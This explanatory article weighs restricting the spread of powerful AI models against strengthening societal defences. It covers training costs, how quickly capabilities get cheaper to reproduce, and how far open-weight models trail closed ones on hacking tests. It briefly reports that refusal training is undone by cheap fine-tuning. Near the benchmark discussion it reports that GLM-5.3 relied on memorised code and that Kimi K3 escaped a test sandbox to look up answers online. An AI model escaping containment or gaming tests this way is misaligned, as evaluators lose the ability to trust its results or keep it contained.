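# Restricting the spread of powerful AI models or securing the world against their misuse

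## What is being restricted, and where defences can be placed

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can write software, answer questions in biology and compose text that passes for a person's, and people can use these abilities to cause harm. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about how to guard against such misuse. Some want to prevent most people from obtaining the most dangerous models, a policy known as nonproliferation, after the term for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Others think this cannot work for long and would rather strengthen defences against attacks, for example by securing computer systems, restricting access to laboratory materials and improving public health services. Much of the dispute depends on what an AI model physically is and how copies of it spread.

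### Weights, training and compute

Powerful AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of small linked units. Each link has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The weights hold what the model has learned, so whoever has them can run the model and change it.

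Training takes a great deal of compute, meaning calculation and the chips that supply it. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, costs far less. Developers use it to make a model refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can use it to undo the refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that undoing them takes only a few dozen training examples and a few minutes. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is also cheap. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly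 capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a leading one.

The expense, then, lies in making the weights. Copying them is copying a file.

### How someone comes to hold a capability

In a hypothetical case, a fraudster wants to trick a hospital's payroll clerk into sending the staff's wages to his own account. He needs several hundred fluent emails, each tailored to its reader and with a plausible reason for urgency. The stakes are lower than in a blackout or an epidemic, but the steps from model to harm are the same.

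Someone who wants to misuse a model can reach it most easily through an account with a chatbot or other service open to anyone. The model is closed, meaning that its developer keeps the weights and customers can use it only through a service the developer controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what such a developer can do: monitor use, limit its rate, detect unusual activity, revoke accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model.

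These powers are not equally effective against him. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that nothing in a phishing email distinguishes it from an ordinary business email. The malicious part is the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model never sees, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary ones too. They are more hopeful about reviewing accounts afterwards, because an analyst can learn far more from hundreds of a customer's requests than from a single one.

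Gated access is stricter. The developer limits the model, or only its riskier functions, to approved users, so a fraudster has to pass for a legitimate customer or use a real customer's account.

He can avoid all this if some developer has published the weights of a good enough model. He can then download this "open-weight" model and run it on his own machine or a rented one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats the availability of open weights as its critical boundary. It lists five properties that set open-weight models apart, taken from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024): more people have access, users can customise the model more freely, they can run it locally, the developer cannot withdraw access, and the developer cannot monitor use.

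Stealing weights would give him the same freedom with a model that its developer never meant to publish. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft, though they doubt that current security would stop the most capable attackers. Weights have leaked, however. In 2023, those of Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company began giving them to researchers on request.

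Lastly, the fraudster could train a model himself. That would be absurd for someone working alone today, but a criminal organisation or a state might do it. They would then not need a developer to give them access, so only the suppliers of chips, data and rented computers could restrict it.

An AI capability is widely available when no developer or state can block or monitor its use, regardless of how many people use it. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of the leading AI systems, but when a system is offered as a closed service, its owner can see and stop that use. An open-weight model with only a few thousand downloads is widely available because anyone can download it. If a model's weights are stolen, the thief's use can't be controlled, but the capability is not widely available until someone posts the weights publicly.

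American policy documents apply the phrase to weights. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, considered whether to restrict "widely available" weights, to monitor them and build the capacity to respond, or to accept and promote openness. It recommended against restriction. For the hospital, though, the capability is what matters, because once any downloadable model can write the emails, keeping better ones closed makes little difference.

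### Four senses of "feasible"

People who call restriction infeasible may mean that no technique for it exists. There is no technique for deleting a file from every machine that holds a copy, for example, but closing a fraudster's account is easy.

They may mean that no state can enforce the rule beyond its borders. The hospital's government can impose it on developers in its own country, but the fraudster can use a model from another. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expect that some countries will remain more permissive even if others make safeguards compulsory.

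Or the objection may be that a restriction costs too much money or takes away too much liberty. A law that forbade every model to write emails would hinder the fraudster, but nobody would accept it. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor regard a government measure as more extraordinary, and in need of a stronger justification, the more it targets harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, the more it burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and the more it bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example by emergency declaration.

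Whether a restriction succeeds also depends on how long it needs to last. One that holds for six months has failed if the aim was to keep the capability from criminals permanently, but it has worked well if the hospital used that time to change how it pays wages. Much of the disagreement comes from not stating the intended period. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner reports that when she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two, although their public case implies keeping the capability out of reach indefinitely.

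A mild rule may be tolerable but last only a few months. To make it last longer, a government has to extend it to smaller companies and more countries, which costs more money and restricts liberty further.

### From the model to the harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact, and sort protective measures by the step each one precedes.

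In the fraudster's case, development means training a model that can write convincing personal messages. Its developer could decline to build that ability, train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or make its output easier to recognise as machine-written. Diffusion is when the fraudster gains access to the model, by whatever route. To limit this, the developer can release the model in stages, offer it only as a service, and remove customers who break the terms. Bernardi and colleagues call these "capability-modifying interventions". A plainer name is model-level measures, since they all act on who builds the model, who gets it or what it will do.

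All defences further along take the model and its spread as given. Bernardi and colleagues call this approach adaptation, and define it as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. It uses world-level measures, which act on targets, materials and institutions.

Use begins when the fraudster generates his emails. To make this harder, the hospital can keep the names and addresses of its payroll staff off its public pages. The state can also make punishment likely enough to put him off. Both are what the framework calls avoidance. (A sentence comes after the crime, but the threat of it works before, which is why Bernardi and colleagues place it at this point.)

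The initial harm occurs when the clerk changes the bank details. Defence means preventing that change after the emails have gone out, for example with a filter that catches them, training for the clerk, or a rule that a second employee must approve any change of account. The impact is that nurses go without wages and the hospital is short of money. Remedy means limiting that impact, for example through insurance or compensation for the staff.

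The main advantage of world-level measures is that they don't depend on which tool the attacker uses. The second employee's approval works the same way whether the fraudster used a chatbot, a downloaded model, a stolen one or no AI at all. Such measures also don't affect honest users of the model, whereas restricting the model usually hinders good and bad uses alike. Their drawback is that many more people have to act. One developer can change a model for all its customers, but every hospital has to adopt the approval rule, and the fraudster can look for one that hasn't. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want most defences placed downstream of the model, concede that these "impose a great cost on the rest of society".

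Defences in the model itself still have a role. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's post, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual abuse images of children.

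A few measures are hard to classify. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes shifting attention from the circulation of weights to the computing infrastructure used to train and run models. Under the framework, control over running a model could count as avoidance, because even after the weights have spread, it denies the fraudster a resource he needs. But it also determines who may run a model, and it raises the same difficulties about borders and liberty as other controls on access, so it makes more sense to count it as a restriction.

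Bernardi and colleagues compare the division to climate policy, in which countries cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. A companion post, AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, adds the example of cars. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept rising, thanks in part to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. The example is only partly encouraging, because the improvement came after decades of deaths, and nobody was trying to defeat the safety measures, as people misusing AI may do. Bernardi and colleagues admit that the pace of AI makes adaptation harder than in earlier cases, and note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

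### The argument that restriction is hopeless

Toner sets out the case for nonproliferation before she attacks it. AI is improving at coding and scientific research; good enough systems could make it much easier to cripple infrastructure or release a new pathogen; enough people would try; present defences would not reliably stop them, and one success could kill thousands or millions. Hence only strict control of access will do. She finds the clearest version in a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose to track advanced chips, lock down the weights of dangerous models and build in safeguards. Toner accepts everything except the conclusion. Her objections and those of Narayanan and Kapoor fit together into a counter-argument:

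1. A fixed capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce.
2. Someone beyond control will therefore reach it and release it.
3. Nobody can undo a release.
4. Rules strong enough to prevent all this are unworkable or intolerable.
5. So effort should go into defences in the world.

Premise (1) rests on Toner's distinction between the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and a fixed capability, such as the help a novice would need to attack a power grid. The frontier gets more expensive to reach over time, while any fixed capability below it gets cheaper. Misuse depends on the fixed capability, so the model behind the emails could harm the hospital even though it was two years old.

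For (2), Narayanan and Kapoor observe in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, with many organisations publishing their code, data and methods, and that malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule. One willing publisher anywhere is enough to make a model available. On (3), Bengio and colleagues grant that hosting sites can take a model down, which is a real barrier to casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Premise (4) rests on the falling cost of training, which forces the authorities to watch more and smaller actors until the regime is, in Toner's words, "both ineffective and freedom-damaging".

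The premises depend on each other more than they may appear to. If an agreement kept every capable developer from publishing its models' weights and kept thieves from stealing them, premise (2) would fail, and the permanence of a release would hardly matter. The argument also covers only misuse by people who obtain a model. Toner says it does not cover efforts to track or limit the frontier itself, or the danger of AI systems escaping human control.

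If all four premises are true, a dangerous capability will become widely available sooner or later. But the conclusion is advice about where to put effort, and it needs two further assumptions.

Toner rejects indefinite nonproliferation but still values delay. She regards the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" and supports limited efforts to lengthen it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that holding back advanced systems might help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare.

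The other is that defences in the world work. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-enabled harm, though some, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature. Toner warns that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly or if the necessary changes are too hard to make.

The two assumptions also affect each other. If the approval rule would stop the fraud but the hospital needs three months to introduce it, delaying the model's release by three months could save the wages. But if clerks approve every request, the same delay only postpones the loss, as does any other temporary restriction.

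## Why a given capability gets cheaper to reproduce

Premise (1) is that a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, and several groups have tried to measure how fast this happens. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a small company might need four years to catch up with a model that only a giant company can afford today. At the high end, it would need about one year.

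### Two kinds of target

Toner sorts policy aims by whether they concern the frontier or a fixed capability. Tracking how quickly AI is advancing, or limiting how many countries can build the best systems, is a frontier aim, so a government can concentrate on the few developers with the largest computing clusters. Keeping a terrorist group from getting help with smallpox is a fixed-capability aim, because the group can wait until a good enough model comes within its reach.

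A rule that covers only the most capable current models does not help with the second aim, because it stops covering a dangerous model once the frontier moves past it. A rule that applies above a fixed amount of training compute has a similar fault. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, points out that it misses small models that can do the same things with less compute. Barnett, whose plan relies on such thresholds, accepts that governments would have to keep lowering them. He expects that control through compute would no longer be feasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

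Toner applies the distinction to export controls on chips. The controls are no use against someone with eight chips in a basement, but they are a more realistic way to limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

### Where the savings come from

Chips do more work per dollar every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, or about 1.4 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the gain at about 1.5 times a year over six decades, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts it at about 1.3. These gains are steady but slow. At 1.4 times a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would take more than 13 years to fall to $1 million.

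Better algorithms cut training costs much more than cheaper chips do. In 2017, according to Pilz and colleagues, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5. If the only change had been chips getting cheaper at their usual rate, it would still have cost about $250. The pattern is the same for language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

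"Algorithms" here means almost any method that gets more capability from the same amount of computation. Kembery describes several. Developers can choose training data more carefully, as Microsoft did when it trained its small Phi models on real and machine-written textbook material. They can also prune a network by removing parts that contribute little, store its weights with fewer digits, or design it so each query uses only a fraction of it.

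Other improvements need no large training run. Someone who already has a model can fine-tune it or build scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it use tools, check its work and carry out a task in many steps. They can also use more compute when running the model, typically by letting it reason at length before it answers. According to a commenter on one of the studies discussed below, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 on a general index of ability without such reasoning and 50 with it.

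These methods also affect models that are already in circulation. Toner worries that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes these models much more capable hackers. A developer may therefore test a model, find it harmless and publish its weights, and a year later others may discover how to get more from it without anyone paying to repeat the training.

### The same improvement helps the largest developers

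The frontier of AI performance grows more expensive to reach, while every lower level gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which chip prices determine how much compute a developer's money buys, and algorithms determine how much performance that compute yields. When chips get cheaper or algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less to reach, and a given investment yields more performance.

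Suppose a new method makes training ten times as efficient. A model that used to cost $100 million now costs $10 million, so more organisations can afford to make one. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a company that still spends $100 million gets a model that would have cost $1 billion before. Large developers therefore move beyond the old frontier at about the time smaller ones reach it.

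A large investor is the first to develop an imaginary "Capability X", followed by a medium-sized company and finally an individual or a small research collective. By then, the large investor has developed much more advanced capabilities. Its lead in performance can persist indefinitely, but that lead doesn't prevent others from developing Capability X.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found both effects in data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The best model at the end of the period used about 5,000 times as much training compute as the best at the start, and compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. But the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score, 15% after correcting for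 lucky guesses, fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

The model also has exceptions. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, so the leaders had little room to improve and others caught up. Some dangerous capabilities may be cheap to develop from the start. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3. They think specialised biological models like it could matter for weapons. There may be no period in which only a few rich companies can build such a model.

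### How fast the cost falls

The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and others, who in 2024 compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports their finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. It leaves out what developers have since learned to do after pre-training, including training models to reason at length.

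Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure a wider range of abilities. Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks that researchers use to compare models, soon become too easy, so no single one covers many years. The researchers, most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They then assumed that

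C = k ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the compute used to train it, k is how much capability a given increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by some amount Δb while C stays the same, F falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated k at 0.168 from models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly factor is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

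The weak point is k, because it rests on only twelve models. The four from the first Llama family imply a factor of about 5 a year, the four from Llama 2 imply 4, and the four from Llama 3.1 imply 20. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress. They also assumed that algorithms improve equally fast for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to test this.

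*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures the fall in training compute more directly. For each of a dozen scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author found the least training compute any model had used to reach that score so far, and measured how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average was a nearly 60-fold drop per year, and the median was 16-fold. Results for single scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so the average isn't very informative by itself. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

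As a check, the post compares two models from the Chinese developer Qwen. The later one, released seven and a half months after the earlier one, performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. If that pace held, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of about 40 a year.

Commenters objected that developers tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks and that test questions may have leaked into the training data. They added that newer models reason at greater length, so part of the saving in training is lost when the models are used. But the most persistent critic still forecast that the training needed to reach one score would fall nearly 13-fold over the following year, compared with the author's forecast of 20-fold. He agreed that 3-fold was too low for this kind of progress.

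The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues left out models trained by distillation because they wanted to measure how compute turns into capability in a single training run. The MIRI post includes them on the grounds that followers will learn from existing models. The post's choice is the right one for premise (1), because someone trying to reproduce a capability can use whatever the leaders have made available, and the harm to a victim is the same whether or not the method was original.

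Other evidence also suggests a factor above 3. The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found took at most 26 months, or at least sixfold a year. A factor between 6 and 20 therefore seems a reasonable guess for catching up, though the data do not rule out values well outside that range. All of this evidence comes from general benchmarks, and none of the studies measured how fast the cost of a dangerous capability falls. The rate also varies by subject. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on competition mathematics, the gain from shared algorithmic progress was 11-fold rather than 7.5-fold.

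### Frontier performance on a gaming card

The cost of running a model matters as well as the cost of training it, because most people who misuse a model will not have trained it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year. According to a copy of the underlying page that the Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, one top-of-the-range gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run open-weight models that matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

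According to the page, small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Even so, it is shorter than the "couple of years" Toner had in mind when she made the same point about gaming chips.

The finding is about using a model, which someone else has to pay to train and then publish the weights for. Falling training costs matter even to a lone attacker who could never afford to train a model, because more companies, universities and states can then produce the one he wants, and he needs only one of them to release it. How far open models trail closed ones depends on what those organisations choose to publish as well as what they can afford.

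### From a yearly rate to a date

The estimates can be turned into a rough waiting time. Let C now stand for what it costs today to train a model with the capability in question, B for the budget of the organisation that wants to reproduce it, and f for the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C/f^t. Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(f)

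For a model that costs $100 million today, the waiting times in years are as follows.

| Yearly factor f | Budget of $10 million | Budget of $1 million | Budget of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, raising a model's cost tenfold, from $100 million to $1 billion, lengthens the wait for any given budget by only 2.1 years at f = 3 and 1.3 years at f = 6. The yearly factor f matters far more, and it is also the number researchers know least about.

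The published factors measure how fast the compute needed shrinks, but compute also gets cheaper. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and chips 1.4-fold, f is 8.4 and the wait for an organisation with $1 million falls from 2.6 years to 2.2.

However, several omissions make the formula underestimate how long a newcomer will take. It counts only the cost of the final training run, but a newcomer also needs data and people. Pilz and colleagues point out that large-scale training takes talented engineers, and that good data may become scarce or end up with a few owners. Newcomers also make mistakes. If an organisation needs ten attempts to succeed, it can spend only a tenth of its budget on each, which adds 1.3 years at f = 6.

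A team may also succeed but get a poor model for its money. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, and after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. At f = 6, a team whose model was at the 10th percentile instead of the 90th would lose about two years.

Secrecy has a similar effect. Leading companies publish far less about their methods than they did in 2019, and Pilz and colleagues think this knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change jobs. In the 50-fold saving that Mertens and colleagues measured, methods particular to one company contributed about as much as shared methods. Shared methods alone produced a 7.5-fold saving between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year. An outsider with no access to a leading company's methods or models may therefore be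 closer to the top row of the table than the bottom.

Finally, the formula leaves out the cost of running the model. The newer Qwen model in the MIRI post took far less compute to train than the older one but cost more to use, because it wrote much more text to reach each answer.

### Objections

Running costs raise a serious objection to premise (1). If the newest capabilities appear only when a model works on a problem for a very long time, or when thousands of copies work at once, owning the weights is not enough to reproduce them. Bengio and colleagues confirm that using more compute to run a system can improve its output. Barnett allows that if dangerous results require enough of this compute, people may be able to get them only on large clusters, which governments can monitor.

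This would buy time, but running costs fall too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance drops by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a task that takes $100,000 of compute today would take $1,000 in two to three years.

Many harmful tasks may also be cheap from the start. The MIRI post cites a study in which language models developed working attacks on software for about $24 each, and concludes that what matters is whether a model can do the task at all. The critic replied that cost still matters for work at the edge of what models can do. They can both be right, because high running costs protect best against the newest capabilities and against people who need to try many times, but only weakly against a state or a well-funded gang.

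Another objection is that the trend may not last. Kembery warns that unknown limits may stop models from shrinking further. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), progress in algorithms so far has also strongly favoured large training runs. Some new methods help only developers with a great deal of compute, so a small organisation gains less than the average figures suggest. If that holds generally, Ho and colleagues' assumption of equal progress at every scale overstates what small budgets can achieve.

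Another possible explanation in the same paper is that developers found methods suited to large runs because they expected to do large runs. If compute became scarce, they might look for ways to get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A chip shortage, whatever its cause, could then speed up the kind of progress that helps small organisations most.

Slower progress would mainly delay the outcome, not prevent it. At a factor of 2 a year, the bottom of the MIRI author's interval, an organisation with $1 million would reach today's $100 million model in 6.6 years. Premise (1) would be false only if progress in both chips and algorithms nearly stopped. However, the difference between one year and six matters a great deal to anyone planning defences, and the evidence does not settle which is more accurate.

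The last objection is that the spread of old capabilities is not dangerous, because defenders will have something better. This relies on the performance effect. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so those with access to frontier models keep moving ahead of those without it. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the leading companies could use their models to find weaknesses in software before anyone can exploit them with weaker models.

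Toner agrees that this can work to some extent in some cases and treats it as one way to use the time before a capability spreads. But a better model helps only if the defender can use its extra capability for protection. In biology, for example, Pilz and colleagues say that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

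## How far open models trail closed ones, and why

Premise (2) is that someone who can't be controlled will develop a model with a dangerous capability and release it. In 2026 the most likely candidates are Chinese companies. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of their leading models, and American licensing rules don't apply to them. When a capability appears first in a closed model, the adaptation buffer lasts until an open-weight model matches it. Researchers call this interval the lag, and several groups have tried to measure it.

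### How to measure a lag

The usual method is to take an open-weight model, look for the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same tests, and compare the release dates. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines it in effect as

lag = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the date on which a closed model first reached its score. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, scored 51 on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months.

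A lag of this kind measures how long ago closed models first had the abilities of the best open model, whereas defenders want to know how long today's best closed model will stay unmatched. When GLM-5.2 appeared, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 on the same index. Defenders can use the figure of 3.4 months to predict when an open model will reach 60 only if they assume that open models will keep following at the same pace.

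Small errors in the scores also produce large errors in the estimated lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, it would have been level with GPT-5, from August 2025, and the lag would have been more than eight months. The margin of error for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159.

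The choice of tests matters even more. In spring 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as closed models two months older. On CAISI's own set, fixed in advance, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months older.

CAISI combines its tests with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

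p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its scale, every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

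The gap was very small on some tests and much larger on others. V4 Pro got 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On a programming test that CAISI had written and kept private, the scores were 44% and 60%. Two reasons for the difference are that good models all score near the top of an easy test and that developers train towards well-known benchmarks. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

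A model can score higher by remembering code from its training, even without any intent to cheat. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Closed models do this too, so the effect on the lag may partly cancel out. Models can also look up the answers during a test. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that Kimi K3, a Moonshot model from July 2026, did this in a cybersecurity test by the company Frontier Security, after it found that it could reach the internet.

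Weak elicitation makes open models seem further behind than they are. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, which takes suitable instructions, tools and enough computing time. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. Even if testers set up an open model carelessly, an attacker with a particular aim has every reason to do it properly.

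Even an accurate benchmark score may be a poor measure of practical usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's models profitable. If this is right, the usefulness of open models has grown more since 2025 than a steady lag of a few months would suggest.

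### The British study of hacking ability

A general index is only a rough guide to dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured one of these, hacking, directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each a candidate for the best open-weight hacking model when it was released, with earlier closed models.

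One part of the study consisted of 70 "narrow" tasks in subjects such as cryptography, finding flaws in websites and working out what a program does without its source code. The institute graded them by the human skill they call for. Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security could typically solve 18 of them, another 25 call for one to three years' experience in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

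At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

The other part was a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The one AISI reports on, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

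The institute estimates from these results that the lag is 4 to 7 months. In unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. It treats results from cyber ranges as weaker evidence than those from narrow tasks, because it has fewer ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The ranges are also easier to attack than a well-guarded company, since nobody is defending them and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the attacker.

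The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28. The open models' figures are estimates, because the institute ran those models through other providers. The low price matters most for attacks that need many attempts. For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could buy about 70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though a weak model may fail at the same step every time.

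The institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. It also warns against assuming the result holds for other capabilities or in the future. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched models from before those jumps, so their lag does not indicate whether open models will make similar ones.

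### The lag in general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months on its general index, with a gap of about 7 points. In May 2026, its estimate was four months and 8 points. The change is too small to count as a trend.

The gap in points suggests a longer lag than the gap in months does. Epoch compares a gap of 8 points to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. A model that is four months behind by the matching method may therefore need closer to seven months of improvement, and that seems the better guide to when open models will reach the present frontier.

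Tests of the same two open models give very different lags.

| Open-weight model | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, "The Last Ones" | more than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects combined | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
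| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects combined | 6 |
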